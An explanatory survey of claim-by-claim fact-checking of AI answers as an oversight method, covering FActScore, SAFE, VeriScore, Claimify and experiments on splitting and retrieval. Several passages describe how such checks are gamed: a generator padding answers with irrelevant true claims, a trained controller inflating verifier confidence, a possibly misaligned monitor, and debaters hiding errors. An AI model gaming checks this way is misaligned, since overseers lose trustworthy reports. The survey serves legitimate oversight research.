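# Checking AI answers claim by claim against retrieved evidence as a method of oversight

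## What claim-by-claim checking is and what oversight asks of it

Claim-by-claim checking tests whether text written by an AI model is true. A program splits the text into short factual statements, looks up evidence for each one, and labels each by whether the evidence supports it. Researchers developed the method in 2023 and 2024 to measure how often language models get facts wrong. It is now also a candidate for supervising models that write more than people can read, or that write about things people cannot easily judge.

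Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Marie Curie and gets this answer:

> Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911, the first person to win two. She shared the second with her husband.

The last sentence is false. The couple shared the 1903 physics prize, as the Nobel Prize website's page *Marie Curie* confirms, but not the 1911 prize. The site's page for the 1911 prize, also headed *Marie Curie*, lists her share as 1/1, and by then she had been a widow for five years.

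The generator is the model that wrote the answer, and the checker is the whole program that tests it. The checker first splits the answer into atomic claims, statements that each carry one piece of information and can be true or false on their own. An answer about Marie Curie might contain six: she was born in Warsaw; she was born in 1867; she won the physics prize in 1903; she won the chemistry prize in 1911; she was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes; she shared the 1911 chemistry prize with her husband. The checker then searches an encyclopedia or the open web for evidence on each claim, ideally finding the two Nobel pages. The verifier, usually another language model, compares each claim with its evidence and gives a verdict, here "supported" for the first five and "contradicted" for the sixth. Finally, the checker calculates factual precision, the share of claims that are supported,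 which here is five out of six, or 83%.

The sixth claim is reworded from the answer. The original sentence uses "she" and "the second", which are unclear outside the paragraph, so the checker has to rewrite it to stand alone, a step researchers call decontextualisation. If the rewrite drops "the second", the claim becomes that Curie shared a Nobel Prize with her husband, which is true, so the checker misses the error.

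### Where the design came from

Most earlier work on factual accuracy dealt with short answers, and work on longer text tended to mark whole sentences. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported with unsupported information, so a single mark for such a sentence would be wrong about part of it. They therefore checked each atomic fact separately. They asked only whether a source the reader trusts, in their case Wikipedia, supports the fact, not whether it is true in an absolute sense.

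In one study, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and paid freelancers checked every fact. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could use a search engine, 71.5%. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the system, and cost $4 to check. Because of that cost, the researchers built an automatic version, whose average scores came within two points of the human ones in its best configurations. They ran it on 6,500 more biographies, which they estimated would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

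Biographies were an easy place to start. The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Dates, jobs and film credits come close to meeting these assumptions, but the choice of source can still cause errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked this fact unsupported because it checked only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, which doesn't mention the director, and not the film's page, which would have confirmed it.

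Google DeepMind's alternative was to search the web. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, together with thousands of test questions on 38 topics. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for measuring hallucination, describes the change as replacing a fixed reference with live search results. According to Zhao and colleagues, who tested SAFE against a rival method of their own, SAFE splits the answer into facts, rewrites each one to be self-contained, and drops those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it writes a query and runs a Google search, five times by default, then decides whether the results support the fact. With SAFE's steps run one at a time, they measured nearly 29 minutes and 49 cents per answer, against 40 seconds and 2 cents for the automatic FActScore. SAFE still cost only about an eighth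 as much as the freelancers.

Both systems assumed that every statement in an answer can be checked. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, showed that on ordinary prose this assumption led SAFE to produce "claims" such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". Their system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with enough detail to identify it. It uses neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns during extraction, and omits SAFE's separate rewriting and relevance steps. The number of verifiable claims depends heavily on the kind of writing. In text generated by GPT-4, Song and colleagues counted about two per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

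*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) calls decomposing, retrieving and verifying the standard sequence for checking long answers. Researchers have kept this sequence but changed some of its details. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting every sentence into atomic claims adds noise, because the pieces lose context or drift in meaning. Its system checks simple sentences whole and splits only the complicated ones.

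### Too much to check, or too hard

Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods that let people supervise AI output they could not reliably judge unaided, whether because there is too much of it or because it is too hard. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to make effective use of limited human supervision when training a model. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as how to supervise "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) combines the two, citing both the burden of repeated human evaluation and the prospect of systems that surpass human expertise.

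Google DeepMind's safety researchers use another term, "amplified oversight", for the problem of difficulty. A footnote by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, explains that "scalable" may also refer to covering a large number of inputs. The aim of amplified oversight, according to Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is feedback as good as a person would give who understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. Their example of the difficulty is a human trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the Go program, and no web page gives that rating.

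Claim checkers were made to handle volume. Saeed and Razniewski had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, and checked claims from them against Wikipedia and 133 vetted websites. At FActScore's rate of $4 a text, having people check the whole collection would cost more than $5 million. Bodkin and colleagues think the quantity of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before its content goes beyond what experts can understand, and they know of no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Their argument is about code, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI now writes at least 75% of their code. The argument applies only partly to claim checking, because a web search can establish where Curie was born but not whether a new program does what its author wanted.

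A checker that can handle many claims can still be useless on hard ones, because people can't easily measure how often it is wrong. When a person could settle each claim in a few minutes with a search engine, people can redo a sample by hand to estimate the checker's error rate, but this doesn't work for hard claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied long research reports written by AI agents, where a single claim can take hours to verify and one report may contain hundreds. Unassisted PhD-level specialists were right on only 60.8% of claims with known answers, so when a checker disagrees with such a specialist, it is unclear which of them to believe. Huang and colleagues also doubt that the usual checking methods transfer to these reports at all, since those methods match short search snippets to simple facts, and checking these reports requires reading and comparing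 whole papers.

Splitting an answer into claims can also fail. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence claiming that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct and not used over political disagreements. When the sentence is split into atomic claims, the claim about precedent, which was the main point, loses the context it needs. That example is within human ability to assess, but Shah and colleagues describe a problem with arguments that are not. It is known from research on AI debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. A debater can break a false claim into many sub-claims of which only one is wrong, and neither side knows which. The result concerns debate rather than fact-checking pipelines, but it gives reason to doubt that splitting a claim into small enough pieces will always expose an error.

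An overall accuracy figure can hide all of this. If an answer has 95 easy claims and 5 hard ones, a checker that is perfect on the easy claims and guesses at random on the hard ones will be right on about 97 or 98 of the 100. That figure gives almost no indication of its accuracy on the five hard claims, where someone might have wanted help. Which claims are hard also depends on who is checking. The online raters whom Jain and colleagues recruited were less accurate than an AI rater even on ordinary sentences from Google's Gemini.

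### Four conditions

A claim checker counts as oversight only if its verdicts are accurate, it doesn't make the same errors as the generator, it remains reliable when the generator is under pressure to pass its checks, and someone can act on the results.

A checker can be inaccurate in two ways. It can accept a false claim, which is a miss, or reject a true one, which is a false alarm. A checker that rejected every claim would catch the false one about Curie's husband but would also reject the true one about her birthplace.

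A verifier with a low error rate can still miss the generator's mistakes if it tends to be wrong about the same claims. For example, if the generator got the 1911 prize wrong because many web pages in its training data confuse the two prizes, a verifier trained on the same pages may find the sentence plausible, and the search may return one of those pages as evidence. Error correlation is the degree to which two models are wrong on the same items more often than chance would produce. Outside evidence ought to reduce it. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge its own biographies with nothing to consult, the estimated precision was 90.1%, against 58.3% from human checkers. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, the estimate fell to 65.1%. The high estimate without passages may reflect a general lean towards answering "true" rather than shared errors, because ChatGPT overrated InstructGPT's biographies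 by even more under the same conditions. Shah and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that the monitoring model is itself misaligned and does not report what it finds.

A model can raise its factual precision by adding true but irrelevant claims. Adding "Warsaw is a city" and "Physics is a science" to the Curie answer raises its score from 83% to 88%, with the false sentence still in place. Training can unintentionally teach a model to do this, which is a form of reward hacking, where a model raises its training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. SAFE's relevance step was meant to remove such padding. Song and colleagues objected that it also removed claims worth checking, and Zhao and colleagues left it out of their own system because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined. Their observation was fair for models that had not been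 trained against a claim checker. But in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with a reward that counts any supported claim as correct, relevant or not, and found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. Deliberate deception is another worry, and Min and colleagues warned that their FActScore may not suit human-written text that contains it.

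Acting on the result is easy in the Curie case. A reader who sees the sixth claim marked "contradicted", with the Nobel page beside it, can strike out the sentence in seconds. With only a score of 83%, the same reader would have to search for the mistake. Acting on the results is harder at scale. In Saeed and Razniewski's audit of GPT-5-mini, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence contradicted only 1.2% of claims and left 30.5% unsettled. Shah and colleagues propose that a monitor that uses few resources should look at everything and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to one that uses more, which may include a person. But if each of a million articles had ten claims checked and the same share were unsettled, there would be about three million unclear cases, far more than any group of reviewers could look at.

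## Splitting an answer into claims

A checker uses a splitter to turn an answer into atomic claims, and it can only test the claims the splitter extracts. If the splitter leaves out a false statement or rewrites it as a true one, no later search will find the error. The splitter is usually a language model working from written instructions and a few examples. The instructions have to cover which sentences contain anything checkable, how finely to divide them, how to make each claim stand alone, and how to handle ambiguous sentences.

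The six claims from the Marie Curie answer raise most of these problems once each is written out for searching:

| Words in the answer | Claim to search for |
|---|---|
| born in Warsaw | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. |
| in 1867 | Marie Curie was born in 1867. |
| won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. |
| and in Chemistry in 1911 | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. |
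| the first person to win two | Marie Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes. |
| She shared the second with her husband | Marie Curie shared the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband. |

Most of these need little more than her name to be searchable. The last sentence can't be searched as it stands because it names no person, prize or year. Adding only her name would mostly bring up pages about the 1903 prize, so the splitter first has to work out from the previous sentence that "the second" is the 1911 chemistry prize.

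### Which sentences contain anything to check

Chatbot answers contain a lot of advice, opinion and filler. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), three annotators went through 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers and found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences.

Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft, splits an answer into sentences and passes each one to a language model, along with the question and some neighbouring sentences. In the selection stage, the model discards the sentence if it contains nothing verifiable, and otherwise removes any unverifiable part, such as an opinion. In the disambiguation stage, it looks for words or grammar that allow more than one reading. If the context shows which reading is meant, the model rewrites the sentence to make that clear. Otherwise, it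 drops the sentence. In the decomposition stage, it splits what remains into claims that each make sense on their own.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with the splitting steps of VeriScore and SAFE, and with DnD, which uses one prompt both to split a sentence into claims and to make each claim understandable on its own. All four ran on GPT-4o.

| | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE | DnD |
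|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable sentences that yielded a claim | 93.9% | 67.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Uncheckable sentences that yielded none | 88.3% | 97.9% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Checkable pieces of information covered | 87.6% | 56.1% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Claims that follow from the answer | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 89.1% |

SAFE and DnD have no instructions for skipping a sentence, and they extracted something from almost every one. VeriScore is stricter, and it skipped a third of the sentences that contained a claim.

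A splitter can extract claims from a sentence and still miss its content. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", it might extract that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, which misses both checkable facts. To measure coverage, Metropolitansky and Larson have a language model list the separate pieces of information in a sentence, label each as verifiable or not, and look for each one in the extracted claims. The splitter's score falls if it leaves out a verifiable piece or explicitly includes an unverifiable one. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the model's coverage labels.

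By this measure, VeriScore left out 44% of the verifiable information, although the claims it did extract were almost always faithful to the answer. Claimify left out about 12%, but that figure comes from its developers' own tests on a single set of answers. Omissions can hide errors from oversight, because a claim that never reaches the verifier can't lower the factual precision. If a splitter returned only the five true Curie claims, the answer would score 100%.

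### How finely to split

There is no obvious point to stop dividing a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It divides naturally into one claim for each state, but a splitter could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure the size of a claim by its atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it:

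atomicity = log₂(number of facts)

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, a claim with two facts has 1, and a claim with four has 2. The name is a little misleading because a higher atomicity means a less atomic claim. Each Curie claim in the table scores 0, while the whole answer has six facts and scores about 2.6. Partly trivial fragments, such as the bare statement that a certain book exists, score −1.

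Very fine splitting can make an error disappear. Suppose the splitter divides the last Curie claim again, into "Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize with her husband" and "Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was the 1911 chemistry prize". Both statements are true. The mistake was in the connection between them, and neither piece contains it. (An answer can also mislead as a whole through claims that are each true, even when the splitter has done its job.)

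The best claim size also depends on the verifier. Lu and colleagues started with human-written atomic facts from the FActScore biographies and repeatedly merged them in pairs to make claims with up to 16 facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with retrieved evidence was most confident on single facts, while a smaller T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident on claims with four facts. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities that the verifier assigned to "true" and "false". In these tests, confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy.

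Lu and colleagues then trained a small controller to choose, step by step, whether to split a claim in two, rewarding it when the verifier became more confident. On claims of two or four facts from PerplexityAI, accuracy was on average 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than with existing ways of splitting. On ChatGPT's claims, confidence also rose but accuracy did not. When ChatGPT's four-fact claims were checked against retrieved evidence, accuracy was 0.65 with the controller and between 0.81 and 0.89 with the alternatives. This is a small case of reward hacking, since the controller had learned to raise the verifier's confidence without making it more accurate. Lu and colleagues think this happened because the verifier was too weak for ChatGPT's more complicated claims.

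In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a splitter with a broader reward, which combined the accuracy of the verifier's probabilities with another model's rating of the claims. Their splitter produced an average of about 8 claims per input, compared with 23 for FActScore's method and 1.7 for Lu and colleagues' controller. It led to the most accurate verdicts across six tests.

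Their results on long answers from Bing Chat show the danger of splitting too little. With the controller, the checker accepted 94% of the sound answers but caught only 8% of the unsound ones. With the new splitter, it caught 50% of the unsound answers but accepted only 61% of the sound ones. The controller still had the higher F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, at 67.6 against 59.2, so choosing a splitter by F1 would have favored the one that missed most of the unsound answers.

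Splitting an answer too finely mostly produces unnecessary claims. Three of the researchers rated claims that several methods had extracted from 25 answers, without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore's claims covered the answers well but scored close to zero for uniqueness, because many overlapped or stated the obvious, for instance that 12 February 2025 is a date. These extra claims inflate factual precision, as padding by the generator does. The same answer can therefore get different scores with different splitters, or with two runs of the same splitter.

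### Making each claim stand alone

The usual test of decontextualisation is whether a claim makes sense by itself. Metropolitansky and Larson object that a clear claim can still lead to misleading search results. They imagine a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may return evidence that he opposes regulation of healthcare, and the verifier will then reject a claim that was true in its original context. The claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount looks incomplete but causes no trouble, because only one court fits the description.

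A test in the Claimify paper measures whether context missing from a claim would change the verdict. A language model writes a fuller version of the claim, with as much of the surrounding context as possible. The checker searches for evidence on both versions and judges each. With Google as the search engine, 6.5% of Claimify's claims passed in the short version while the full version failed on both sets of evidence, which suggests that checking the short version missed an error. Another 5.0% failed in the short version and passed in the full one, which suggests a false alarm.

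In a further 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with the claim that someone called Miller "has been described as an architect". The original sentence was about Stephen Miller and Donald Trump's immigration policies, but the search might return a page about a Miller who designs buildings, so the correct verdict would rest on irrelevant evidence.

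About 81% of Claimify's claims avoided all of these problems, compared with 78 to 79% for the other splitters. The advantage is small, and with every method, roughly one claim in five lacked important context.

When the splitter adds context to a claim, it may add something that the answer did not say. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes an answer that gives a false birth date for Lanny Flaherty, the actor from the earlier film-credit example. If the splitter writes the correct date into the claim, the verifier will mark it as supported, and the answer will be credited with a fact it got wrong. The same could happen with the sentence about Curie, because a language model that has learned the history of the prizes might interpret "the second" as the 1903 prize to make the sentence true.

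One safeguard is to check the claims against the original answer before checking them against the retrieved evidence. Huang scores a split on whether the claims together cover the original text, what share of them follow from it, and how little they repeat each other. If the splitter corrects a birth date, the resulting claim should fail the second test because it doesn't follow from the text. More simply, Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets so that readers can see what the splitter added, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

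### Sentences with more than one reading

In the Curie answer, the order of the prizes makes it clear what "the second" means. Suppose the answer had instead said that she won Nobel Prizes in Chemistry (1911) and Physics (1903), and shared the second with her husband. The statement is true if "the second" means the second prize listed, which is physics, but false if it means the second prize she won, which was chemistry, so a splitter that picks one reading in effect decides the verdict.

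Claimify extracts claims from an ambiguous sentence only if a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the question and the surrounding text. Otherwise it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, not even the parts that are clear. The ambiguity may be in the grammar rather than in what a word refers to. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about AI advancing renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces water use on farms, most readers will assign one achievement to each. If it only describes both companies as environmental pioneers, Claimify extracts no claims from the sentence.

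Refusals were rare, at between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences depending on the language model. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity, so nobody knows whether these were the right sentences to refuse. Removing the disambiguation stage lowered the coverage score from 83.7 to 75.9 but barely changed the result of the decontextualisation test. Claimify can also fail to detect missing information. For example, "The unemployment rate decreased in California" gives no date, and the verdict may depend on the date, but Claimify may miss this because no phrase in the sentence has two meanings.

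The splitter built by Magomere and colleagues can similarly reject a sentence that "cannot be decontextualized". A checker that rejects sentences should show the reader which ones. Otherwise vague sentences go unchecked without affecting the score, and a model that writes vaguely will look more accurate than one that makes specific claims.

### Does splitting improve the verdict?

Splitting takes extra computation and introduces errors, and researchers disagree about whether it makes verdicts more accurate. To test this, they usually have a verifier judge a passage whole, then judge its pieces separately. They combine the results for the pieces into one verdict and compare both verdicts with the known truth.

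Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried to explain why earlier tests had conflicted. Splitting gives the verifier simpler claims, on which it makes fewer mistakes, but every extra claim brings another chance of a bad split or a bad search result. They express the net gain as

gain = (accuracy on the pieces) × (1 − E) − (accuracy on the whole) × (1 − e)

where e is the error from a single search and E is the combined error from splitting and from all the searches on the pieces. Take some invented numbers, with e at 5% and E at 20%. A weak verifier that is right 70% of the time on whole passages and 90% on pieces gains 5.5 percentage points from splitting. A strong one that improves only from 88% to 92% loses 10.

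Their experiments followed this pattern. On single claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting raised the balanced accuracy of a weak verifier, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger verifier, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts. The effect of splitting also depended on the length of the text. Splitting a single sentence only made the results worse. For passages of nine sentences, the F1 score rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

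Some of the damage came from bad splits, not from splitting itself. Hu and colleagues identified four kinds of error: missing context, ambiguity, too many pieces, and changed meaning. They had a model look for and correct these errors in FActScore's splits of some ChatGPT answers. Balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for the unsplit answers.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that the evidence matters more. They took 399 complex rumours that people had posted on Twitter during five news events and split them into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators judged each small claim and marked the passages in news articles that settled it. A language model then judged the rumours under several conditions:

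| What the model received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour and the articles | 0.56 |
| Small claims with human verdicts, all the articles repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Small claims with human verdicts, each with its own passage | 0.63 |
| Small claims without verdicts, each with its own passage | 0.55 |

The best result depended on people having already checked every small claim, which is the checker's job. Without their verdicts, the model did slightly worse than with no splitting, even when each claim was perfectly matched to a passage. In a smaller test that used the model's own predicted verdicts instead, it scored 0.60 with matched passages and 0.43 with the articles repeated each time. Akhter and colleagues also tested two other datasets, without human verdicts or matched passages. Splitting made no significant difference on one and lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688 on the other.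 Checkers such as SAFE search separately for each claim, so they come closer to the matched condition if the search finds the right passage.

*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) reports the largest loss from splitting, a drop in accuracy of 27.6 percentage points, from 88.7% to 61.1%. This was for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on short claims from FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset. The splitting was unusually rigid, because the model had to sort each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and judge these parts separately. With ordinary atomic claims, the same model scored 93.3%, better than with no splitting. Across two models and four datasets, the effect of ordinary splitting ranged from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 4.6, so the large drop is strong evidence against fixed slots but only weak evidence against splitting in general.

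Dey and Collomosse also found that comparing the evidence with the full claim once more before giving a verdict recovered, on average, about half of the accuracy lost by using slots. This comparison would also help with the Curie claim that splits into two true statements, since evidence for those statements does not show that she shared the 1911 prize.

The experiments favour splitting when the passage is long, the verifier has trouble checking several facts at once, the pieces keep their meaning when separated, and each piece has its own evidence. They count against splitting when the text is already one short claim, or when the verifier is strong enough to check the whole text at once. All the verifiers tested were small models. If Hu and colleagues are right, today's much stronger models have less accuracy to gain from splitting.

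But one verdict on a whole passage, like a bare score, doesn't show the reader where the mistake is. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors are easier to locate by checking claims or sentences. Its methods use no outside evidence. Most of them involve asking the generator the same question several times and treating a statement as doubtful if the other answers don't agree with it. The paper scores each method on how well it separates true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best methods scored between 0.67 and 0.80 on claims, depending on the generator and the subject, and never more than 0.72 on sentences.

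Sentences are harder partly because they mix true and false information. In GPT-4o's biographies, 79% of the claims were correct but only 53% of the sentences. Smaller units did not suit every method. One method turns each statement into a question and checks whether the generator answers it consistently. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes a question about her profession, but she is also a comedian and a writer, so a different answer doesn't mean the statement is wrong. A sentence listing all her professions worked better. Claims also take more work to check. Bouchard and colleagues counted about five per sentence, so a checker that searches for each claim separately needs about five times as many searches as one that checks whole sentences.

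## Finding evidence and judging each claim

Once the answer has been split into separate claims, the checker has to find text to compare with each one and decide what that text shows. A true claim looks unsupported if the checker searches in the wrong place, and a false claim can pass if the checker misreads the right page.

### Where to look

A checker can take evidence from a fixed collection of documents, Wikipedia, the open web, or the sources the answer cites. Each of these leaves some true claims without support.

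| Evidence | Good for | True claims it tends to leave unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection | Subjects that a known set of documents covers | Anything outside the collection |
| Wikipedia | Well-known people, places and events | Subjects with no article, and details that appear only on another page |
| Open web search | Recent events and obscure subjects | Details deep inside a page, or in specialist journals |
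| The answer's own citations | Private files and sources that a search would not find | Claims with no citation, or with a broken link |

The smallest fixed collection is a single document. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, check each claim in a summary against the article it summarises. This shows whether the summary is faithful to the article, but a summary that faithfully repeats the article's errors also passes. Saeed and Razniewski use a much larger collection of 133 vetted websites, including encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. They needed it because Wikipedia had articles on only 56.7% of the subjects that came up, and they preferred it to an ordinary Google search because it keeps out low-quality pages.

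Even when Wikipedia has an article on a subject, the article may omit much of what is known. Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, a difference big enough to change the ranking of the models they were comparing.

The answer's own citations are a convenient source of evidence, and they can lead to material that no search engine covers. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which every claim comes with a pointer to its source, and the checker fetches that source itself. If the claim is that someone's savings goal for a house is $20,000, a program compares the number with the stored value. A claim that needs interpretation goes to a language model that sees only the claim and the cited text. The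 checker rejects any claim whose source it can't fetch, so a generator gets no credit for inventing a citation.

A real source can still be misleading evidence, because the model that wrote the answer chose it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports an experiment on models that answer from memory and then add a citation. The researchers changed the retrieved passages so that none contained the original fact, which meant that a model that still gave the fact must have remembered it. They then tried to pick out these answers with a small entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. It did no better than chance, scoring 0.53 on cited claims from Qwen2.5-7B, where guessing scores 0.5. On average, it rated the claims from memory as better supported than the rest. The paper attributes this to models answering from memory and then picking citations that agree with what they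 have written.

Only 35 of the cited claims came from memory, so the score is imprecise. But the cited passage contained the model's value for none of those 35, compared with 96.5% of the claims that came from the passages. Simply searching the cited text for the value, as *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* recommends for exact claims, would have caught all 35.

### Writing the query

To search the web, the checker has to turn the claim into a query. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), the checker searches for the claim on its own if it has at least eight tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the claim is shorter, the checker puts the user's question in front of it. The false claim that Curie shared the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband is long enough to search on its own.

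Other systems have a language model write the query. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to turn each claim into a yes-or-no question. The Curie claim would become "Did Marie Curie share the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband?"

Both queries contain the answer's mistake, which affects the evidence used to check it. A search engine given "Curie", "shared" and "husband" will favour pages with those words. Some will be accurate pages about the 1903 prize, and others may contain the same mistake.

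Saeed and Razniewski avoid this by searching only for the subject's name. For every claim about Marie Curie, their checker would search for "Marie Curie" and use the same text, either her whole Wikipedia article or up to three of the best pages from the vetted websites. But a general page may not mention the detail in question, as with the film director missing from Lanny Flaherty's Wikipedia page. This probably accounts for some of the many claims that their evidence left unsettled.

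A compromise is to name the event but leave out the disputed part. "Who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" should lead to the Nobel Prize website's page for that prize without suggesting that Curie shared it.

### Snippets, whole pages and second searches

A search engine shows a title and a short extract, or snippet, for each page it finds. Many checkers read only the snippets, which is fast but loses context. Suppose a snippet about Curie contains only the words "shared the Nobel Prize with her husband Pierre". It doesn't show which prize this was, so the verifier may accept the false claim, although the full page would give the year as 1903.

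Zhao and colleagues designed their checker, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), to rely less on snippets. The verifier first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, a language model rewrites the claim to make sense on its own and writes one Google query, and the verifier reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. BAFE counts a claim as an error if neither the page nor the search results support it. Checking an answer took about 7 minutes and cost 7 cents, roughly a quarter of SAFE's time and a seventh of its cost. BAFE's verdicts also matched human labels more often than SAFE's did.

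SAFE runs five searches per claim. Zhao and colleagues think the extra searches didn't help because they often returned the same results, and because too much text can distract the verifier. In one case, repetitive snippets led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. They also credit Wikipedia's continuous text, which can include details that search snippets omit. For example, Wikipedia describes the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla's stage work over several paragraphs, but SAFE marked as unsupported a claim that he had appeared in numerous plays. Its snippets mostly gave his profession and a few film credits, and some included the note "Missing: career plays", which Google adds when a page lacks some of the search words.

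These are individual cases. The overall comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of searches, because BAFE also differs from SAFE in starting with Wikipedia, reading page titles and deleting the "Missing" notes.

BAFE's design also favours acceptance. Only claims that the first level finds unsupported go on to the second, so the second level can correct false alarms but can't catch false claims that the first level accepted. It also gives false claims that the first level rejected another chance to pass. To catch the Curie error, the verifier would have to reject it twice, once with evidence from Wikipedia and once with evidence from Google.

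Wang and colleagues found that giving the verifier more text made it catch fewer errors. GPT-4o-mini caught 16% of the sentences that should have failed when it had ten snippets per sentence, 11% when it had twenty, and 9% when it had five passages selected from the full text of web pages. Adding a second search, targeted at the part of the sentence that the first had left unsettled, raised the ten-snippet result from 16% to 52%, but the share of sound sentences the model accepted fell from 95% to 89%.

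Repeating much the same search may therefore add little, as Zhao and colleagues found, while a new query about a specific gap can add a lot. The improvement can't all be attributed to the second search, though, because Wang and colleagues' system also rewrites the unsettled part as a smaller claim before judging it again.

A search system can retrieve text related to a question without finding evidence that answers it. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of a test set on Mexican regulations, describes a change to a search system that raised its coverage, meaning the number of questions for which it found similar enough text, from 25 to 44 of 50. The number of questions for which the retrieved text contained the answer rose by only one.

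### How verifiers reach a verdict

The simplest verifier is a small entailment model. It takes a passage and a claim, and gives the probability that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. It doesn't write an explanation. Oukelmoun and colleagues use one with 435 million parameters, small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. They divide the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives 31 chunks ranging from the whole document to short passages. The model compares the claim with every chunk, and the claim's score is

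score = (highest probability of support in any chunk) − (highest probability of contradiction in any chunk)

A clearly positive score means the claim is supported, and a negative one means it is contradicted. If no chunk has much to do with the claim, both probabilities are low, the score is close to zero, and the claim is unsupported. If, for example, a chunk about the 1903 prize gave the Curie claim a 0.40 probability of support and a chunk about the 1911 prize gave it a 0.95 probability of contradiction, the score would be −0.55 and the claim would be contradicted.

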